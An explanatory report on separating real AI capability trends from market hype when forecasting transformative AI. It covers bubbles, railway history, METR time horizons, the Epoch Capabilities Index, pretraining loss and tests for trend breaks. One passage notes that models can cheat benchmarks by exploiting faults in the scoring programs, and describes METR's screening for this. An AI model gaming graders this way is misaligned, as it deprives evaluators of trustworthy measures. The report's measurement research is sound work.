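# Distinguishing Real AI Capability Trends from Hype When Forecasting Transformative AI

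## What a capability trend and a hype cycle are

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence with a large and lasting effect on living standards or human survival, for instance through much faster economic growth. Researchers, governments and investors try to forecast when it will arrive. The capabilities of AI systems have grown quickly since 2022, and so have the money, attention and confidence around them. Some of that confidence follows from the progress, but some may come from rising share prices and repeated stories. Forecasters have to separate the two before estimating a date.

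### The terms

The definition above follows *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi. In 2016, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Luke Muehlhauser complained in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encountered this definition pictured something much too small. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death or the two world wars.

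Both definitions are based on AI's effects. The Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* entry points out that artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead refers to what a system can do. Defining a term by effects leaves the threshold vague. According to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), it is far from obvious which changes would count as comparable to the industrial revolution. Two forecasters can agree about what every future model will be able to do and still give different dates, because one is predicting when a capable enough model will arrive and the other when economic growth will speed up.

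A **timeline** is a probability distribution over the date at which a defined level of AI arrives. People usually quote only its median. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra put the median for transformative AI at 2052, with a 15% chance by 2036. Two years later Cotra's median was 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recounts. The median had moved twelve years earlier but the 15% date only six, a difference readers would miss if they saw only the medians.

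A forecast can also assign some probability to transformative AI never arriving. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models each month as a trial that might produce the breakthrough, stops after 60 years, and assigns the remaining probability to "never". As years pass without a breakthrough, their probability shifts to later years and to "never". Suppose a forecaster had put 10% on years that have now passed and 45% on the ten years after them. If no breakthrough occurred, the probability for those ten years rises to 0.45 / 0.90, or 50%, even without any news about AI.

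A **capability trend** is the change over time in what AI systems can do on a fixed measure. Successive models have to take the same test under the same scoring, or the trend will mix changes in the models with changes in the test.

A **hype cycle** is a rise and fall in expectations about a technology that is larger than the change in the technology itself. The research firm Gartner popularized the idea with a curve that climbs from an "innovation trigger" to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climbs more gently to a "plateau of productivity". Real technologies may or may not follow this curve. By this definition, identifying a hype cycle requires comparing expectations with a capability trend.

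A **bubble** is the part of a price that exceeds fundamental value and rests on the hope of selling to someone else for more. Fundamental value is the discounted value of the payments that investors expect from an asset. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, write the price as a sum:

P = F + B

where F is fundamental value and B is the bubble. In the standard theory, B can persist among investors who know what they are doing, provided that

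B(today) = E[M × B(next period)]

where E is an expectation and M is the stochastic discount factor, the weight investors put today on a unit of consumption in each possible future. In the simplest case, with a constant discount rate and no premium for risk, investors must expect the bubble to grow at the rate of return they require.

If a share will pay $5 a year forever and investors require a 5% return, F is 5 / 0.05, or $100. If the share sells for $140, B is $40, and buyers must expect B to grow to $42 within a year. But if the payments grow by 2% a year, F is 5 / (0.05 − 0.02), or about $167, and the share is cheap at $140. Nobody observes F directly, so anyone who calls a price a bubble is also forecasting payments, often without saying so.

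### Four quantities that move separately

The term "AI boom" may refer to what models can do, what people use and pay for, what companies invest, or what people expect.

Researchers observe **capability** by testing models. It changes in steps, when a developer finishes a new system. Andrews and Farboodi counted 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, about one every five or six weeks. Capability seldom declines, and a model can do the same work after a market crash as before it.

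**Use** shows up in surveys and in AI companies' revenue. It tends to lag because a firm that buys a new tool must still reorganise its work around it. Wang and Chen cite the economist Paul David, whose 1990 comparison of the electric dynamo and the computer showed that such reorganisation can delay productivity gains. A Gartner survey found that only 22% of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or adopted an AI-first approach. That figure could double without any new models if firms learned to use the old ones, or stay flat during a year of rapid technical progress.

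Company accounts and funding rounds record **investment**. Construction already under way tends to continue, while new funding can fall sharply within months. Mark Minevich (2026) reports in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* that global AI funding fell from $239.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $103.3 billion in the third. Investment is also easy to mistake for use. Wang and Chen report that the chipmaker Nvidia took in $75.2 billion in data-centre revenue in a single quarter. Many of the customers who paid it were buying capacity that they still have to sell.

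**Expectations** change the fastest of the four. Forecasts and surveys record what people expect of the technology, and share prices reflect, less directly, what they expect of profits. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sold shares to the public for the first time. The market valued it at $2.01 trillion just before noon and at roughly $1.75 trillion by the close, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Claude is very unlikely to have become less capable during the afternoon in which the company lost about $260 billion in value.

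### Two questions and four cases

The questions "Is transformative AI near?" and "Is AI overpriced?" can have any combination of yes and no answers. The first is about capability and its effects, and the second is about what the owners of particular assets will receive. "Overpriced" here means that the price is higher than the asset's future payments will support, whether because of a bubble or because investors honestly misjudged the payments.

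| | AI assets overpriced | AI assets not overpriced |
|---|---|---|
| **Transformative AI near** | AI soon speeds up growth, but rival developers cut their prices until customers receive nearly all the gain and shareholders lose. | AI soon speeds up growth, and a few developers keep enough of the gain to repay those who bought their shares. |
| **Transformative AI far off** | Models stall as useful assistants, while share prices had assumed that they would replace most office work. | AI becomes a solid, ordinary software business, and its profits cover what investors paid. |

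The case where AI succeeds but its shareholders lose is worth taking seriously. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovating companies in the United States kept only 3.7% of the value of their new ideas between 1948 and 2001, with the rest going mostly to consumers. Tim Harford (2025) concludes in *Are bubbles good, actually?* that if the gains from AI divide in a similar way, AI could be very good for society and a catastrophe for those who paid for it.

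The rows and columns also differ in scope. The question of when transformative AI arrives has one answer, though an uncertain one, while the question about price has a separate answer for each asset. Wang and Chen judge that the largest public suppliers of AI infrastructure have substantial support from revenue they already earn, while some application firms with thin profits and some speculative data-centre projects show signs of a bubble, so on their view there are AI assets in both columns.

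### The railways of the 1840s

Britain's "Railway Mania" is the best-documented case of a technology that succeeded while its investors lost money. Most of the figures here come from Andrew Odlyzko's *The Railway Mania* (2012). Between 1844 and 1851, the network in service grew from 2,240 miles to 6,890. Customers used the larger network, and annual revenue, calculated as miles multiplied by revenue per mile, rose from about £7.3 million to £15.3 million. But the leading index of railway shares fell 64%, from 167.9 in mid-1845 to 60.5 at the end of 1849.

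New railway lines cost more and earned less than promoters had predicted. Promoters had said that a mile would cost about £20,000 to build and bring in £2,000 a year. The actual cost was 50% to 100% higher, and revenue on the new lines was mostly between £1,000 and £1,500 per mile a year. Investors who had expected yearly revenue of a tenth of the construction cost got nearer a twenty-fifth, before running costs. They had hoped for dividends of 10% at a time when government bonds paid about 3%, but received an average of about 2.8% over the decade from 1849, according to an estimate in Odlyzko (2012), *Charles Mackay’s own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*. In 1855 the *Economist* called the railways an honour to the age but said that "commercially, they are great failures."

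The separate quantities also peaked at different times. Railway share prices peaked in mid-1845, but construction spending kept rising until 1847, partly because shareholders paid in instalments as the work proceeded. The general forecast of the technology was reasonable. Most supporters and opponents of the boom agreed that Britain would need 20,000 to 30,000 miles of railway, and disagreed only about how fast to build it. The network reached about 20,000 miles around 1920, so someone who bought shares in 1845 because of that forecast was right about the network's eventual size but expected it some seventy years too early.

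Investors who put money into the earlier railway boom of the mid-1830s and held on earned more than they would have from government bonds. Their success was one reason investors were confident in the 1840s.

Heavy losses also don't prove that there was a bubble in the strict sense. Gareth Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, compared railway shares with other shares and found that, after allowing for short-term dividend growth, the market priced both consistently throughout. Investors predicted the next changes in dividends fairly well but later ones badly. In terms of P = F + B, Campbell's finding implies that investors misestimated F and that B was small at most. Odlyzko reads the episode as a mania, but on either account a forecaster could have learned very little from the losses about whether railways worked.

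Odlyzko, whom Harford interviewed, is unimpressed by the comparison between railways and AI. People in the 1840s at least understood how railways worked and what they were for. The railway boom shows that a technology can succeed while its shareholders lose, but not how likely that is for AI.

### Two errors, and why they matter now

Confusing the two questions produces a mistake in each direction.

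One mistake is to conclude that transformative AI must be far off because AI share prices are too high. A sceptic in 1849 could have made the same argument about railways. Shares can be overpriced because construction went over budget or competitors drove down profits, and neither is much evidence about the technology. Low revenue is relevant to a timeline if customers are staying away because the systems cannot do the work, but then the evidence is the systems' failure, which a forecaster can examine directly.

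The opposite error is to conclude from AI's fast improvement that prices are right. Capability affects fundamental value only through the payments that reach shareholders and the weight that shareholders put on them. Nordhaus's 3.7% is a reason to doubt that the payments will match the progress. Shareholders could also put less weight on the payments. Andrews and Farboodi point out that a payment would be worth nothing to investors after human extinction, or in a world where everyone could already consume without limit, so very powerful AI might be a reason to pay less for a share.

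In November 2026 a reader could easily have made either error, by taking Anthropic's flotation as proof that transformative AI was close or warnings about the AI market as proof that it was not. The flotation, on the 19th, was the largest on record, with 980 million shares at $83 each. A day earlier Minevich had written in *Fortune* that the AI bubble was cracking, and the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) had warned that valuations depended on very ambitious earnings expectations. Minevich drew neither conclusion, and expected the technology to keep advancing while the financing came under strain. A week later the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and reported in the same summary that the capabilities of the most advanced systems had continued to grow.

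Keeping the questions separate suggests an order of work. The first step is to assess capability by choosing measures that enthusiasm cannot affect, testing whether an apparent change in the trend is real, and looking for results outside the benchmarks. The second is to examine forecasts, since forecasters may be projecting recent gains too far forward or copying one another. The third is to study prices by dating the boom, judging how much of it expected profits can justify, and tracing how investment and progress affect each other. Interest rates and the reactions of bond markets to new models may give separate evidence of what investors believe. The last step is to combine the evidence into a probability of transformative AI by a given date.

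## Choosing measures of capability that hype cannot move

Downloads, revenue and press coverage are poor measures of capability because attention directly raises them. Enthusiasm alone does not make a model better at a test, but it can affect which tests people write, which results developers publish and how much computing they buy for each attempt. A test score is a better measure only if the testers have kept these influences out of it.

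### What a measure needs

Evaluators have to score every model on the same tasks in the same way, as the definition of a capability trend requires. The answers also have to stay out of the training data. Developers train models on enormous amounts of internet text, and a model that has seen a solution may reproduce it without being able to solve a similar new problem.

Test conditions also have to stay the same. Testers run a model inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its attempts, and a different scaffold can change the result a great deal. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, but 70.3% on the standard setup. Zvi Mowshowitz reports both figures, from the test's organiser ARC Prize, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2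 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Astra is therefore behind Fable on the standard setup, though comparing its 100% with Fable's 79% would put it ahead. The perfect score shows what Astra can do with suitable support, but it doesn't belong on the same trend line as standard scores.

A score also means little unless we know how much the attempt cost. Models often do better when they can reason for longer or try again, so a developer with plenty of investors' money can raise a score by spending more on each task. On a chart, this looks the same as a better model running at the old cost. Tom Cunningham's July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* surveys ways to compare AI agents as their performance changes with spending. METR is a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do.

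Tests also need to be hard enough to leave models room to improve. Scores on MMLU, a broad exam that developers long used to compare models, came so close to the maximum that the exam stopped separating good models from better ones. Its lead author, Dan Hendrycks, then co-wrote a harder test called Humanity's Last Exam. The best model scored 13.4% when that exam came out in early 2025, and Google's Gemini 3.1 later scored 44.7%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The new exam is clearly harder, but nobody can tell from the scores how much harder, so measuring a trend across different tests requires a common scale.

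### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled people to complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it has a 50% chance of completing. When a model can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

METR times tasks by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each one as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. These professionals have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in one hour and four hours would make it a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate, usually an expert's. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity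 of AI time horizons*, put the share of tasks with estimated times at 29%.

Each model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. In an analysis for METR (2026), Alexander Barry sets out the curve that METR fits to each model's results:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the length of the task, and the fit finds the values of h and β that best match the passes and failures. When t equals h, the difference between the logarithms is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, the curve gives a 40% chance of success on a 24-hour task and an 80% chance on a task of about 71 minutes.

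The 50% chance is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed around a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

To get the trend, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The doubling time is how long the horizon takes to double along that line. METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the exponential growth is a finding rather than an assumption. Nguyen and Fithian criticise much else about the method but do not dispute that growth.

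In January 2026 METR revised its tasks and enlarged the set from 170 to 228. The estimated doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The stable long-run figure is weaker confirmation than it seems, since METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. So a reasonable change in the tasks can shift the estimated recent trend by a fifth without any change in the models.

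METR also switched to different testing software, and ran five models on the original tasks in both systems to see whether the switch affected the results. The horizon of OpenAI's o3 was 94 minutes in the old software and 78 in the new, and GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. For these two models, the difference in scores was larger than chance would explain. The effect is small compared with a trend that covers several orders of magnitude, but large enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models.

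### The ceiling

By early 2026 the best models were close to the limit of what METR's test could measure. The revised set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. None took over 30 hours.

In February, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. In March, it removed a mistaken term that had made all the fitted curves too shallow, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who had joined METR, reported the new interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and declined to take the 12-hour estimate literally (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

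Barry then tried other defensible choices. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Barry also improved Opus 4.6's results artificially, so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, yet its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. With no failures on easy tasks to fit, the curve dropped more steeply and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Most of the alternatives stayed inside METR's published interval, so METR had been honest about its uncertainty. But that interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers more than three and a half doublings, or about 15 months of progress at the post-2023 rate.

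In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. Its next large update came on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's current position, that capabilities "are getting harder to measure", in the rest of its title.

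The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The longer tasks extend the measure's range, but their lengths are estimates, so the measure now relies less on the direct timing that made it attractive.

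### Objections to the time horizon

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the graph is too flawed to be worth saving. The tasks are unlike real work because a program can mark them, they involve no other people or agents, and a single mistake rarely ruins the result. In METR's original study, no model passed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin also objects to how METR timed humans. It found many of its testers through its staff's professional contacts and paid them by the hour, with a speed bonus that most could not expect to win. On some jobs from METR's own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors, so a "five-hour task" might take an hour for somebody who knows the project.

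METR accepts much of this. It advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer, and says that models do worse on messier tasks. In a January note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original study, adds that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. They are 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software. Kwa still defends the growth rate, which a uniform error in the task lengths would not affect.

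Suppose one model has a measured horizon of one hour and another, a year later, has one of eight hours, which is three doublings. If METR had overstated the length of every task by a factor of four, the true horizons would be 15 minutes and two hours, which is still three doublings. But if METR had overstated only the long tasks by that factor, the true horizon would have grown from one hour to two, a single doubling. Witkin thinks the errors are uneven in this way, because familiarity with a project probably saves more time on long tasks than on short ones.

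Kwa answers that the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. That is roughly thirteen doublings, so a fourfold error at the top would remove two of them. This is a good defence of the trend since 2019, but a weaker one for recent years. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes to 320 minutes, or six and a half doublings, and the same error would remove nearly a third of them. Kwa mentions a colleague's related worry that METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025 because humans haven't been timed on most of the longer tasks.

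ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried uncertainty about the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers would change them by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger testers, which would affect the doubling time. On present evidence, forecasters can rely on the growth rate much more than on any one model's horizon, though the rate for the last two years is less reliable than the rate for the whole period. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original study had just 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models advanced during 2025,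 and gives this as a reason not to rank individual models by their horizons.

Public solutions may also distort the measure. Of the 35 groups of related tasks that Witkin could check, 11 had public solutions. When Barry reran the analysis without public tasks, most models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, which partly answers this concern. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, but almost all of that drop came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public ones. Barry suspects that the model is just good at optimisation problems. But Barry counts only 34 of the 228 tasks as public, a smaller share than Witkin found, so the rerun may have kept some of the tasks that worry Witkin.

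Models can also cheat, for instance by exploiting a fault in the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious attempts, and several people review these before it settles the scores. In the January revision it removed 15 tasks and changed 53, in some cases because they were too easy to cheat on. A missed case of cheating matters most among the longest tasks, which have few other results to outweigh it.

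Test scores can also mislead when the AI passes without cheating. Kwa concedes that developers can train AI on any task a program can grade, and that they do so heavily, so scores will tend to overstate real-world performance. In March 2026, for example, METR found that software project maintainers would reject about half of the recent AI-written code that passes one popular test.

The 80% horizons are less certain, though they might seem more practical. Barry found that reasonable alternative curves could double them for recent models. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* instead estimates that they are about ten times too long, because METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty for its length and ignores how much difficulty varies. Kwa calls the 80% figure "kind of an afterthought". A forecast that depends on reliable automation should not start from it.

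### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI approaches the ceiling differently, by combining many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that a bad model and a terrible one can both score 0% on a hard test, although an easier test will separate them. If enough models take overlapping sets of tests, a statistical model can place them all on one scale, even when the oldest and newest never took the same test.

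The method is item-response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. The calculation estimates all three together from the scores. Suppose that a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and an α of 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 should score 50%, one at 150 should score 73%, and one at 160 should score 88%. The ten points between 150 and 160 add less to the score than the ten before them, because the model is approaching the benchmark's ceiling.

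The scale's zero point and unit size are conventions. Adding 100 to every C and every D would leave all the predicted scores the same, and so would doubling the gaps between them while halving every α. Epoch AI sets GPT-5 at exactly 150, so a model at 150 is not 50% more capable than one at 100. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.07 and GPT-5.3 Codex 156.22, but their intervals, roughly 153 to 157 and 154 to 160, overlap so much that the scores hardly show which model is better.

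The index avoids the ceiling of any single test as long as people keep writing harder ones, but it depends on which tests they write. If new benchmarks concentrate on mathematics and coding just as developers train models for those subjects, the index will increasingly measure what the models have been trained to do. Epoch AI found a recent acceleration on several measures but not on WeirdML V2, where models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent training may not have focused on such conditions.

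Converting ECI scores into other measures also introduces errors. Because METR's tasks are unreliable above 16 hours, some forecasters have used ECI scores to infer the time horizons of newer models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such estimates with figures OpenAI and Google report for work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Much of that gap could come from comparing tidy tests with messy work, and the 80% horizons were already doubtful. The comparison still shows that a converted score establishes little about the length of real jobs a model can do.

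### Whether the units mean anything

Some critics go further and argue that no scale of AI capability has meaningful units. The step from Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours, to Opus 4.6, at about twelve, was larger than all earlier progress when measured in hours, but it was only about one and a quarter doublings, a small part of the rise since 2019. Both descriptions fit the data, so the data alone cannot show which is right about "capability". The ECI has the same difficulty, because treating its steps as equal assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve.

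Nguyen and Fithian provide some evidence for the objection. They used the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty changes with human time, instead of assuming that it rises steadily with the logarithm of that time. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A possible reason, based on METR's recordings of its testers, is that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes people often spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

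The objection holds against claims that one model is "twice as capable" as another. It also weakens claims that progress has sped up, because a line that is straight on one scale can curve on another. It matters less for forecasts of when models will reach a particular level. Kwa's main extrapolation was that the horizon would reach a month of work, or 167 hours, in 2030. To test that, a forecaster needs a credible set of month-long tasks, but doesn't need every doubling to represent the same amount of progress.

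### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is much further from anything a user would notice. In pretraining, developers teach a model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. The loss measures how badly the resulting base model predicts text it has not seen:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39. At one third the loss would be 1.10. Lower is better.

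Loss helps separate capability from hype because measuring it involves no human testers, scaffold, repeated attempts or pass mark. It also has no ceiling of the usual kind, although it cannot fall to zero because some of any text is unpredictable. Comparisons require the same text for every model, divided into tokens in the same way and absent from all the models' training data. Outsiders usually have to rely on the developer for both the choice of text and the result.

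A major weakness of pretraining loss is that it measures only the base model. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. This can teach the model to reason at length, check its work and use tools, but a loss measured beforehand doesn't capture those gains. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had similar pretraining loss but ECI scores of about 127 and 147, so anyone who followed only the loss would have missed nearly all of that progress.

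A fall in loss is good evidence that base models are improving, but finished systems may still be improving when loss is flat. Nobody has a dependable formula for predicting how much a given fall in loss will increase the length of tasks a system can complete or the amount of useful work it can do.

The three measures fail in different ways, so agreement between them is worth more when they do not share the distortion in question.

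| Distortion | Time horizon | ECI | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the training data | Exposed; 34 of 228 tasks in the January 2026 set are public | Exposed through the public benchmarks it includes | Exposed if the test text is in the training data |
| Different scaffold or tools | Exposed; o3's horizon was 94 or 78 minutes depending on the software | Exposed through each benchmark's setup | Not exposed |
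| More spending per attempt | Exposed | Exposed | Not exposed |
| Ceiling | Severe above 16 hours on the January 2026 tasks | Mild while harder benchmarks keep appearing | None in the usual sense |
| Choice of material | Mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity | Whatever benchmark writers favour | Whatever text the developer picks |
| Cheating on tasks | Exposed, especially on long tasks | Exposed where a benchmark allows it | Not exposed |
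| Errors in human timing | Exposed; affects levels more than the growth rate | Not exposed | Not exposed |
| Units | Familiar, but equal multiples are not equal steps | Arbitrary zero and unit | Exact, with no known conversion into useful work |
| Missing gains from reinforcement learning | Not exposed | Not exposed | Severe |

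## Testing whether a change in the trend is real

Most claims that AI progress has sped up come from a chart on which a line gets steeper. The steeper part could be a change in the underlying slope (a trend break), a single jump in level followed by progress at the old pace, or noise. Each implies a different forecast, but the three can look almost the same over a year or two.

### How easily a break fits noise

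Suppose a capability measure rises by exactly two points every quarter for three years. We can imitate measurement error by adding one digit of π to each quarter's score. The first 120 digits, starting with the 3, give ten series of twelve quarters, all with the same true slope and no break. We then fit a hinge to each series, which is two straight lines that join at a break. We place the break at whichever quarter from the third to the tenth gives the smallest squared error.

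| Series | Quarter of the fitted break | Points per quarter before | Points per quarter after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2.67 | 2.10 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.62 | 2.19 |
| 3 | 10 | 1.91 | 4.47 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.70 | 2.07 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.34 | 2.47 |
| 6 | 10 | 2.02 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 10 | 2.48 | −0.81 |
| 8 | 5 | 2.23 | 1.45 |
| 9 | 5 | 2.49 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.03 | 2.26 |

In three of the ten series, growth appears to have more than doubled, and in two it appears to have stopped or reversed. Forecasting from these apparent changes makes the error larger. For the third series, the hinge predicts a score of 50.7 one year after the data end and a straight line predicts 38.6, while the process that generated the numbers would give 36.5 on average.

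A simple safeguard is to penalise curves for complexity. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does this for every extra number a curve needs, and a hinge needs two more than a straight line, the date of the break and the change in slope. With twelve points, the hinge has to reduce the squared error by about 34% to outweigh the penalty. The best of these ten reduces it by 30%, so the BIC correctly favours the straight line every time.

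### Scoring curves on later data

A stricter test compares how well rival curves, fitted only to early data, predict later results. The analyst first chooses the data series, including which models count and where the series starts, before seeing which curve predicts best. The analyst then lists the rival curves, fits each to the early data, and measures its error on the later data. Finally, the analyst drops points one at a time to see whether a different curve predicts best.

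Choosing which version of the data to use before running the test matters because even published scores change. One Epoch AI table gave GPT-5.2 an ECI score of 152.03, two points behind Gemini 3 Pro, but a later table gave it 153.31, slightly ahead.

Epoch AI ran a test of this kind in April 2026 on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and two indices it built, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems. It compared eight curves. The slowest was a straight line, y = a + bt, and the fastest was a hyperbola, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which reaches infinity at the date t₀. Five others were a line with one break (kept only if the BIC favoured it), a line with a small logarithmic bend, a quadratic, a power law and an exponential. The eighth was a pair of independent lines, one for reasoning models, which work through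 a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models.

For the ECI, the first fit used data up to June 2024. Epoch scored each curve's predictions for later models, added one more model to the fitting data, and repeated this until the data ran out. It calculated errors over several forecasting distances but had chosen six months as the main one beforehand, which guarded against picking whichever distance gave the most exciting result.

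Epoch also prepared the data in four ways. One version included only models that set a new record, and another included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two converted the records into daily values, because a period with many releases otherwise gets more weight and can look like faster progress. To test stability, Epoch dropped single models, or a tenth of the daily data at a time. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials was included among the best performers. Epoch describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

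The two-line curve did best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On the ECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet set a record of 130.0 in June 2024, and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 twelve weeks later. According to Epoch AI, the best models without reasoning were gaining six points a year, so o1-mini's score was about ten months ahead of that trend. Since then the record has risen by 14 points a year.

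The acceleration is well supported, but its shape is uncertain. Several curves that bend upwards did nearly equally well on each measure, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate. It also could not isolate a cause, because developers began using more reinforcement learning, more computing per answer and long written reasoning within the same few months.

WeirdML V2 was the exception, because one straight line fitted its data best. Its tight limits on attempts and tools may explain this, but it also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real break could have gone undetected.

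The agreement between the other three measures is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them rely heavily on programming and mathematics. A computer can check whether a program runs or an answer is right, and reinforcement learning needs thousands of such checks. Nobody can check a legal strategy or a management decision as easily. Developers had also explicitly targeted coding and mathematics. We would therefore expect faster progress on these measures whether models were improving faster at everything or only at work that a computer can check.

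### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same body of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by Cotra and Denain (2026) for METR, fits a hinge (two straight lines that meet at a point) to these losses. In the fit, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

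The fit omits an unreleased internal model. METR's other fits give ratios from four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). All of these fits show a change in the same direction, but the figure of seven depends on which one is used.

Standard scaling laws relate a model's loss to the computing power used to train it. Under those laws, each tenfold increase in computing power reduces loss by less than the one before, so steady growth in computing power should produce a curve that flattens. Something else must have changed, either in the models or in the measurement.

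Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the different tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, that it adopted with GPT-4o. If a passage takes 25 tokens at an average loss of 0.80, its total loss is 20. If a new tokenizer divides the same passage into 24 tokens, an equally good model has a loss of 20/24, or 0.83, per token. That increase would cancel more than a year of progress at the earlier rate. An uncorrected change in 2024 could therefore make the years before 2026 look too flat, although it couldn't produce the steep fall afterwards. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact and that OpenAI admits its test text is small, but he doubts that an artefact explains the shape.

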